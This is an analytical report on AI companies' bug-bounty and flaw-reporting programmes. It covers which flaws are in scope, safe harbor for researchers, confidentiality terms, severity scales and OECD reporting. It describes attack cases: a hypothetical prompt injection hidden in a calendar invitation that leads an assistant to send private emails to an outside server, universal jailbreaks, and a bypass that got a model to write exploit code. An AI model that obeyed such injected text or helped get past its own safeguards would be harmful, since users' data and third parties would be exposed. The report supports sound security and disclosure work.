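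They also used archived copies to see when the rules had changed. The earliest AI rule they found was an exclusion, which Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 as of August. The pledge may have contributed, but the increase also followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which companies had far more AI products to write rules about. Among the nine vendors with the most developed AI rules, three reported following frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima Code.

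### Which flaws are in scope

The policies mentioned particular AI flaws 140 times, each time either accepting or excluding reports of them. The percentages below are shares of the mentions of each flaw, not of all 264 vendors.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions accepting it | Mentions excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
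| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In parts of their paper, Piao and colleagues also give 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

Three vendors explicitly accept jailbreaks and eight exclude them. With so few vendors, the share accepting jailbreaks would rise from 27% to 36% if just one of the eight began accepting them. The three that accept them now make up about 1% of the whole sample.

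The figure for harmful output probably overstates how many companies want reports of offensive or dangerous answers, because the researchers counted insecure output in the same category. Insecure output can mean that an application passes a model's text to other software without checking it. An attacker could use that weakness to run code, so even a security team with no interest in what the chatbot says to users would want to know about it.

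Model extraction means stealing a model's design or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies have a reason to pay for reports of it because the model is their property. Policies also accepted 29 of the 32 flaws (91%) that companies defined by a familiar security failure, such as someone reading another customer's data. A finder who can show that a strange prompt exposes someone's files therefore has a much better chance of having the report accepted than one who calls the same discovery a jailbreak.

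### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors told outsiders how to report AI flaws, though some paid nothing for the reports. The 115 silent vendors had a reporting channel but had not updated their rules to address AI. Almost all of the 103 restrictive vendors had no channel, and seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

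The researchers found 49 vendors that did not say whether they accept reports of AI flaws but used platforms such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose forms include categories for these flaws. Someone could select "prompt injection" and send a report without knowing whether the company would consider it.

Several signatories appear among the study's examples:

- Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic were among nine "active supporters", which describe the AI flaws they want and usually explain how to test for them.
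- Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Nvidia were among 29 vendors that added AI products or flaws to their existing rules with little explanation.
- OpenAI and Cohere were among eight that sent AI issues to a separate channel, such as a form or an email address, without offering a reward.
- Samsung was silent.

These labels mostly reflect how clearly a company explains its rules. The researchers counted Google and Meta as active supporters, although both exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's label is out of date because the researchers finished collecting policies before the company opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

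Most of the 264 vendors had made no pledge, so the 36% without a channel is not the share that broke one. Among model providers, which include most of the best-known signatories, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their rules. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel.

A company's published policy also does not always show which flaws it will fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no rule about AI flaws but had fixed one that let attackers use prompt injection to run code on a user's machine. The researchers could not measure private bounties, so the study provides little information about the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected people to find jailbreaks.

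Despite its generous policy, OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, according to the 2026 essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The most likely explanation, the essay suggests, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have judged reports strictly. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects and why.

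### How the scopes compare with recorded incidents

The researchers then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, researchers and users submit. Of 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024, they linked 320 to vendors in their study.

Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Piao and colleagues group these as content safety, for a total of 41%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about it. Companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them. Those two subjects accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

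The highest figure the researchers give for content-safety harms is 47%, which does not quite support the statement in their introduction that "most" public incidents concern content safety. The database also relies heavily on press reports. Journalists are likely to cover a chatbot that invents a scandal about a politician, but they may never hear about a security vulnerability that a company fixes quietly.

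Some incidents also don't point to a flaw that someone could usefully have reported. If a person uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a politician, the generator may have worked as its makers intended. Still, the gap between 41% and 5% is too large for these problems to explain easily. It suggests that companies design their programmes around the flaws security teams know how to handle, and that the programmes don't cover many of the harms the public hears about.

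Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content problems through dedicated reporting tools and share data that would let outside researchers study the harm. They do not conclude that companies should pay for all these reports.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks and bad output

Google has explained its exclusions in more detail than most companies. When it added AI to its bug bounty programme, Google (2023) published criteria that excluded jailbreaks and false statements produced "in your own session", but accepted prompt injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. The difference is whether the attack affects anyone besides the attacker.

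This test suits a security bounty but works badly for dangerous information. Someone who gets instructions for a chemical weapon also does so in their own session, but the victims would be people who have never used the chatbot. Google also excluded harmful answers that were already available online, which is reasonable but would have been unnecessary if only harm to other users' accounts mattered.

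Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give a second reason. Google distinguishes a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes from a useful feature. It may not want to remove the feature, so it has to limit large-scale misuse instead. Chatbots present the same difficulty, because a model that can write a convincing scene about a criminal is useful both to novelists and to people who use fiction to get around its safeguards.

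Jailbreaks are also numerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At OpenAI's current top rate for biology jailbreaks, a hundred separate rewards would cost $5 million, and the model might still have other jailbreaks. The companies running such bounties have limited this cost by paying only the first person to succeed or by restricting who can take part.

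Staff may struggle to confirm a genuine report because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A jailbreak that worked for the finder may fail when an engineer tries it. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta gave as a reason for excluding some reports that they could not be reproduced consistently.

Setting a price for a jailbreak is difficult too. Microsoft advised in 2024 that a jailbreak's severity depends on the safeguard it bypasses. The same method might make one product swear and another help with a cyberattack. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots as "low severity on their own".

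The Edinburgh researchers counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors said that the finder could not show enough impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected of a model. Five mentioned reproducibility and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the problem, although Google and OpenAI have made that argument prominent.

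### Google's case for product feedback

In October 2025 Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme and kept the exclusion. It told researchers that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wanted jailbreaks reported, but through the feedback tools in its products.

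Kotsovinos and Flynn, both Google vice-presidents responsible for security, gave the practical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). They wrote that the feedback tools record details such as the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to work out what went wrong. The staff can then use what they learn to retrain the model, which takes longer than patching software.

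This argument is convincing when applied to ordinary bad answers. If thousands of users mark a model's medical advice as unsafe, the pattern may be more useful to Google than any single report, and a bounty team would waste time judging each complaint. The argument is less convincing for a universal jailbreak, because the most valuable part of that report is the method, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google's feedback tools give users nowhere to explain it.

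Google's earlier rules had also caused confusion. The programme's managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new rules are clearer but can still be misread. SecurityWeek reported that they exclude prompt injection. Yet *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, an August 2026 summary by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, includes the theft of sensitive data through prompt injection among the problems the programme covers. Google appears to judge a prompt injection by its result, so a finder has to show what an attacker could do with it.

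### Whether companies can fix what people report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work. They argue that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If they are right, a single good report can help a company block many similar jailbreaks as well as the one reported.

They do not give figures for how often this works, and blocking one class of jailbreak leaves others. The large number of known jailbreaks suggests that a company will never find them all, but many combine the same few techniques, so a defence against one technique might stop a large number at once. A bounty could be worth running even if it never made a model completely secure, just as software companies have paid for bug reports for years without expecting to find every bug.

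Google could also reward universal jailbreaks and continue to send individual bad answers to product feedback, since its rules for abuse already make a similar distinction. Under those rules, a technique for posting large numbers of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report about one business with suspicious ratings does not. A universal jailbreak is closer to the technique because it works across many requests, while one offensive answer is closer to the suspicious business.

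OpenAI and Anthropic already use a version of this approach in their private bounties. They require a jailbreak to get the model to answer a fixed set of questions, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as valid. The method suits severe, well-defined dangers. Such a test would be harder to write for bad medical advice, where the right answer may depend on the patient.

In September 2025, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on how far companies could adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The two bodies proposed principles for two kinds of programme, according to Professional Security. A Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme pays for reports of ways around a model's safeguards, and a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme accepts them without necessarily paying. The principles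 drew partly on the Institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

Both bodies broadly supported the idea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought programmes could help companies maintain safeguards after releasing a model and encourage researchers to disclose problems responsibly. They recommended that companies clearly define what counts as success. They also recommended that companies review their safeguards and deal with any weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders.

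They also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share it. This would partly answer Google's case for product feedback. If a researcher could attach a session ID to a report, Google's staff could look up the model version and context and also read an explanation of the method.

The British bodies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme would not automatically make a model safer. They left open how companies should fix weaknesses, what incentives to offer, and how to judge severity without knowing where someone will use the model. These are among the difficulties companies cite when they exclude jailbreaks, but the British bodies treated them as questions for further research and did not think companies had to solve them all before accepting reports.

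### Three reports and where they go

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a calendar invitation and sends it to a second account they control. When they ask that account's AI assistant about the day's meetings, the assistant reads the invitation and follows the instruction to send private emails to an outside server.

A typical programme would accept this report because the attack reaches another person's account, exposes sensitive data and has a result that staff can check. In October 2025 Google offered up to $15,000 for an attack of this kind on one of its main products. OpenAI's public safety programme would also consider the report if the attack worked at least half the time. The researcher might still not be paid if someone had already reported the same weakness.

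A researcher using only their own account, and taking nobody's data, might find a jailbreak prompt that makes a chatbot answer almost any dangerous question. Google's bounty team would reject the report as a content issue and direct the researcher to product feedback. OpenAI's public safety programme also excludes jailbreaks.

The researcher might be paid if the prompt produces biological weapons information and a company admits them to its private bounty. OpenAI would pay up to $50,000, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives Anthropic's maximum as $35,000. If the prompt gets hacking help from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic would accept the report through its unpaid programme. Even if the prompt works equally well in every case, the outcome depends on the subject of the dangerous answers and on who found the jailbreak.

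For the third report, the researcher asks a chatbot to score the same job application several hundred times, changing only the applicant's name. The chatbot gives lower average scores to names common in one ethnic group. No single answer looks wrong, so the bias appears only when the researcher compares all the scores.

Most programmes would probably reject this report of biased scoring. Nobody has broken into an account, and a feedback button attached to a single response is poorly suited to submitting several hundred responses. OpenAI makes exceptions for harmful flaws that have a specific fix, but this one probably has none. A company could also argue that biased scoring is not one of the "unsafe behaviors" in the White House pledge.

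Programmes can accept reports of bias, however. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gave bounty hunters an example query for testing its AI for bias. Skyscanner had an easier task than the maker of a general chatbot, because its product answers a much narrower range of questions. A chatbot maker could narrow the task by inviting reports about one use at a time, such as scoring job applications, and stating how large a difference in scores would qualify.

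## The conditions placed on people who report

A researcher who has a chatbot score the same job application several hundred times will probably use a script. That alone could break the company's terms of service, which Longpre and Appel point out may prohibit "automatic data collection". The researcher may therefore need permission before running the test. If the company accepts the report, it usually also decides how serious the flaw is, whether to pay, and when the researcher may talk about it.

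### Permission to test

An AI company's usage policy forbids certain uses of its models, and its terms of service let it close accounts or sue when someone breaks that policy. People who test a model's safeguards have to ask for output the policy forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these rules deter honest researchers as well as criminals.

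According to the paper, researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company that never signed the pledge. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. One case is public because it happened to Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found what the paper calls a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

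The threat of legal action is less well documented. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around certain technical protections. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal pressure come mostly from older disputes over software security. In their nearest AI example, OpenAI defended itself against the *New York Times* by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

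The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research on a model's behaviour. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the department's wording doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

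No one knows how many people these risks deter. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which they acknowledge left out anyone who had already given up. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. But they describe researchers choosing milder attacks to stay out of trouble, an effect that a count of suspended accounts would miss. If this is common, companies hear less about the most serious flaws than about others.

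The paper asks companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them a proper appeal. Because someone planning a crime could claim to be a researcher, legal protection would depend on how a person had behaved, and someone who never reported the flaw could not claim that protection afterwards.

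A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to carry out than a promise not to sue them, because a company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images even for a test.

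### Which signatories offer safe harbor for model research

In 2024 none of the seven companies compared offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security research. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The change shows that a company could make such a promise quickly if it wanted to, but Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A hobbyist, for instance, might not count as academic.

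It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise still applies in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure policy has no safe-harbor wording of its own and refers researchers to the bounty's page for the rules.

Anthropic's promise is clearer but narrow. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic kept that phrase in its May 2026 bounty rules. Both documents exclude model testing, so neither clearly protects people who email jailbreaks to the company.

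The security contact file of xAI, now SpaceXAI, contains no safe harbor. Under its terms, researchers take part at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 in damages from the company.

HackerOne (2026) tried to make such promises standard in January. A company that adopts its AI research safe harbor agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. Adoption is a small commitment because, according to HackerOne's guidance, it doesn't change which reports a programme accepts, so a company could protect people who look for jailbreaks and still refuse to pay them.

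The same guidance advises against making a company the only judge of good faith, a power Anthropic reserves for itself. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement of the AI version named no adopters. The AI safe harbor field in Anthropic's programme record was blank in May, which leaves unclear whether the company has declined it.

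A voluntary European code contains a stronger promise, but only to independent outside evaluators. The European AI Office published the code, for developers of general-purpose AI, on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). A speaker says in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, that leading AI labs have signed its safety chapter. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits companies to give these evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find.

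In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or use their findings as a threat. The code specifies that publishing under an agreed timetable does not count as a threat. This clarification is useful because Anthropic offers safe harbor only for "unconditional" disclosures, and a cautious researcher might wonder whether naming a publication date counts as a condition.

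The European protection covers only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its published criteria. It does not cover someone who happens to find a jailbreak while using a chatbot at home. OpenAI therefore appears to be the only signatory to have promised safe harbor for model research by people it had not selected, a promise it made in 2024.

### Admission and confidentiality

The programmes that pay for weapons-related jailbreaks solve the permission problem by choosing their testers, who then know that the company wants the testing. But Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. It is unclear whether these complaints about research access in 2024 also apply to the bounties, but a company that chooses its testers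 could favour people it knows.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the confidentiality agreements that accepted researchers sign. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Under both agreements, researchers may have to stay silent about a flaw even after the company fixes it, and they can't warn anyone without permission if the company never does.

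Coordinated disclosure let a researcher who found a flaw tell other affected companies while the first one worked on a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the new agreements allow this. A universal jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a rival's, but a researcher who has reported it to OpenAI under the agreement can't be sure they may tell Google. Google's users could then remain exposed to a jailbreak that OpenAI already knows about.

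Both men would benefit from looser terms, which would let them publish and take credit for more of the jailbreaks they find. Gleave's organisation also tests models for OpenAI, which gives him some reason to be careful in criticising the company. The article quotes the contract terms directly, so readers need not rely on either man's description of them.

These agreements predate AI companies' reporting programmes. Legal scholars have described how confidentiality terms spread through ordinary bug bounties, and Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its own faults. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI's first security bounty also required researchers to wait for the company's authorisation before publishing, which it aimed to give within 90 days.

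| Programme | Confidentiality agreement | When the finder may publish | Telling other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Required | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Required | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | None | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Anthropic, public security bounty | None mentioned | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Allowed for similar flaws |

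Anthropic's security bounty rules require researchers to wait for the company's written confirmation before publishing. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who follows them could wait indefinitely, though the company writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Researchers in the closed bounties also can't see the rubrics that companies use to grade their submissions, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They know only the basic test, such as getting a model to answer five biology questions with one prompt. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to give a successful attack a lower grade. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the large developers, finds that the companies dispute its severity ratings and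 decide for themselves when to fix flaws.

The two authors offer no example of a company knowingly underrating a report, and secrecy would make one hard to find. But a case from June 2026 shows how far apart two honest assessments can be. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this, and in one instance the model also wrote code to exploit one. When the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

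Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. It concluded that the bypass was minor and had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product and had a strong interest in getting the product back on sale. The comparison with weaker models is still sensible, but nobody had agreed beforehand that it was the right one.

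Anthropic's draft severity scale was its response. The scale scores a cyber jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

The total determines a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic can raise the level afterwards but cannot lower it, so it cannot play down a finding that way. But someone at the company still chooses the four scores, and there is no independent appeal process.

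The scale also lowers a technique's score when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, giving it zero for how easily attackers could find it. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because attackers can't use a method they don't know. But if a company used the scale to set rewards, researchers who kept quiet could earn less for the same discovery.

### Payment and repair

An accepted report may still earn nothing. OpenAI makes awards for partial success in its biology bounty at its own discretion, and xAI is never obliged to pay under its rules for security reports. Hacker News users complained that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. A researcher whose work was rejected would be unpaid and still bound by the agreement.

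Companies promise little about fixing the flaws that people report. Anthropic says it will acknowledge security reports within three business days and make "best efforts" to finish its investigation promptly. It sets no such deadline for jailbreaks reported by email. After the Fable 5 dispute, the company announced round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels for jailbreak reports and promised to start deploying defences immediately against the most severe jailbreaks.

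xAI's *Trust & Safety* page assures people who report problems, "We take every report seriously." Barton-Cooper's warning about chemical weapons still got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silences, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Legal scholars raised that concern about AI developers in 2024. It is a plausible motive, but there is no evidence that it was xAI's, and an understaffed inbox would produce the same result.

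When a company fixes a jailbreak, the public may never find out. Software vulnerabilities often receive an entry in the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each one a reference number. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour from its policy on these entries. If the finder has also signed a confidentiality agreement, neither side is likely to publish a record of the flaw.

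### The case for secrecy

The companies have good reason to keep some reports quiet. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak for weapons information, it is dangerous until the company has a defence, and nobody can remove it from the internet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree on this point, and accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful responses, because these could help someone build a weapon.

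A jailbreak may still be dangerous after the first fix, because a small variation might get past the new defence or the original might still work on another company's model. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A company that expects a new version of an attack to succeed has reason to be cautious about explaining how the earlier one worked. Publishing the questions in a biology bounty would also let future entrants prepare for them, so the company would have to write new ones.

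These arguments justify a delay, and perhaps permanent secrecy for certain details. They don't justify preventing a researcher from saying, a year after a fix, that a company's safeguards had failed and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would allow such a general account once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers notify governments and other affected companies.

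Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that coordinated publication can work. Fable 5 is good enough at hacking to have alarmed the US government, yet researchers sign no confidentiality agreement. They can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other companies about the same method. If these terms are safe for attacks on computer systems, a blanket ban on discussing weapons jailbreaks, even after they are fixed, needs a better justification than the danger of early publication.

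The comparison is limited because published details help defenders more in hacking than in biology. Anthropic also described the Fable 5 jailbreaks known by the end of June as minor, so a severe case may not yet have tested its open terms. Coordinating the timing also gives the company some control over the publication date, so a serious disagreement could still cause a long delay.

The European code offers a model for severe cases. It lets a company delay an evaluator's publication by up to 30 business days, and for longer only if "exceptionally necessary". A weapons jailbreak with no fix would presumably qualify for a longer delay, but the company would need a reason for it. In June, Anthropic made a repair within about 30 business days. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests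 than before. The government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them.

OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software lets it publish without the maker's agreement if the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence or if the two sides disagree about severity. Weapons jailbreaks call for more care than most software bugs, but participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no equivalent right, no matter how slowly OpenAI acts.

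### Whether the terms attract or repel researchers

The companies promised an incentive for reporting flaws, and these conditions affect how much that incentive is worth to a researcher. A professional bounty hunter may gladly agree to stay silent for $50,000, but an academic who needs publications, or a young researcher trying to build a reputation, might prefer to report the flaw unpaid and be free to discuss it.

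Money seems to attract testers. In one public test of Anthropic's defences, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic's earlier invitation-only bounty had 183 participants, so the company can find willing testers. These figures don't show how many would have taken part without the money, or how many more would have joined the closed bounty on less restrictive terms.

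The evidence that confidentiality deters people from reporting is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that signing an agreement was "a lot to ask". They also say, without giving figures, that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. Online complaints are a poor guide to how common a view is, and some people may post on X for attention. HackerOne expects researchers to favour programmes with good legal protection, but it sells the platform on which companies advertise that protection.

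Driving researchers away could do harm, because a jailbreak they don't report may still reach criminals. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that people may sell jailbreaks on a black market if they have no legitimate and well-paid way to report them. This argument for paying researchers applies equally to those put off by the confidentiality terms.

One of Anthropic's two kinds of jailbreak programme pays for reports and requires confidentiality, while the other does neither. The two also cover different subjects and admit different people, so a difference in the number or quality of reports would not show which condition caused it. A better test would be for Anthropic to start paying for cyber jailbreaks without changing the programme's other terms, and then publish how many valid reports it received before and after.

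## What companies told governments and the press

Signatories have described their reporting programmes to the British government, a magazine, a policy institute and the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The first accounts date from October 2023, when companies published safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. The British government had asked how outsiders could report vulnerabilities, but each company wrote its own commitment, according to *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author found a simple email address for press contact at every company within minutes, and concluded that companies can make themselves easy to reach when they have a stronger commercial reason.

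In July 2024, a year after the White House signing, companies told *MIT Technology Review* what they had done about their promises. Companies also replied to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, in the winter of 2024–25. In its reply, Amazon referred to security vulnerabilities "including in our AI technologies". That plainly covers a break-in through an AI product, but it is unclear whether Amazon also wanted reports of jailbreaks or biased models.

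Companies chose what to describe in all these accounts, so the accounts are hard to compare. The OECD's questionnaire was the first attempt to ask all the companies the same questions.

### The OECD's questions

The G7 had asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft between July and September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group.

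The OECD's draft *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) had a separate section for Action 2, the part of the Hiroshima Code that encourages third-party reporting. In the three questions about outsiders, organisations had to tick yes or no to show whether they could receive reports from third parties, made their reporting channels accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders, and had incentive programmes for disclosing vulnerabilities. Each question had a box for an explanation, and there was another box for links to documents such as disclosure policies.

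On 7 February 2025, the OECD launched a different form, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, in which the three questions no longer have separate boxes. In question 1e, the OECD asks first whether the organisation uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats, then whether "vulnerability and incident reporting mechanisms" are open to a diverse set of stakeholders, and finally about "incentive programs for the responsible disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities". The organisation answers all of this in one box.

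Question 1f has the same problem. It covers both whether and how the organisation uses independent outside experts to assess risk and whether it has "mechanisms to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities by third parties". Hired experts and strangers who email a company about a jailbreak are both outsiders, so a company can write several paragraphs about the experts and appear to have answered the whole question.

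In the pilot, the OECD asked only about incentives for disclosing "vulnerabilities", which a security team could read as break-ins. The new wording is better because it adds "risks" and "incidents", which can include model flaws. But the OECD did not ask which of these an organisation pays for, so a company that offers a bounty for only one of the three can answer truthfully by describing it.

None of the form's 39 questions asks how many reports outsiders sent, how many the company accepted, how long it took to reply, how much it paid or what any bounty covered.

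The OECD also put questions 1e and 1f in a section labelled with Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10 of the Code. Third-party reporting comes under Action 2, which appears in the labels of two later sections. Anyone using the labels to check what a company had done about Action 2 would therefore start with those later sections rather than the one containing questions 1e and 1f.

The OECD presumably combined questions to keep the form short, which is reasonable for a voluntary exercise. But it kept one yes-or-no question in the same part of the form, question 1d, which asks whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. All six signatories that filed in 2025 answered yes. A tick reveals little without an explanation, but nobody can overlook the question. The pilot had required a tick and also left room to explain.

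### What the signatories answered

Six signatories each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed in April, and Amazon on 31 October. The table compares their answers about testing and outside reporting. For contrast, it includes NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The page counts come from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

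| Company | Pages | Bounty named | Route for model flaws | Figures on outside reports | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | "Bug bounties", with no details | Not stated | None | Behind a link |
| Google | 28 | Vulnerability Reward Program | Feedback buttons; bounty covers unspecified "issues" in AI products | None | In the report |
| Microsoft | 60 | Bounties extended to AI products | Product feedback; bounty's coverage unclear | None | In the report |
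| OpenAI | 30 | Bounty on Bugcrowd | Feedback form, with no reward mentioned | None | In the report, with links |
| Salesforce | 34 | Yes, but not under 1e | Product feedback; bounty's coverage unclear | More than $23 million invested in bounty | In the report, under other questions |
| Amazon | 23 | "Bug bounty programs" in general | Not stated | None | In the report, with a pointer to its safety framework |
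| NTT | 12 | None in place | Planned help desks | None | In the report |

Every signatory that filed mentioned a bounty. Those that specified that the bounty covers AI products can claim on that basis to have taken the second White House route. None of the six explained which model flaws, if any, would earn a reward.

Microsoft gave the fullest account. Outsiders send their concerns through the researcher portal of the Microsoft Security Response Center, where expert teams assess them. If a concern is serious enough, specialists coordinate the work of finding the cause, fixing the problem and informing the people affected. Staff then usually review what happened and make longer-term improvements. Microsoft addressed both of the OECD's questions about outsiders where the OECD asked them, describing its incentives under 1e and referring to the portal again under 1f.

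Microsoft's answer gave researchers little guidance on what they would receive for reporting a flaw. The company wrote that it encourages disclosure of "issues of concern, including risks and potential vulnerabilities and incidents" through bounties, public thanks and conferences. Less than a year earlier, its Copilot bounty had excluded jailbreaks, according to Transformer. A jailbreak is an issue of concern, but Microsoft did not explain whether reporting one would earn money, thanks or nothing.

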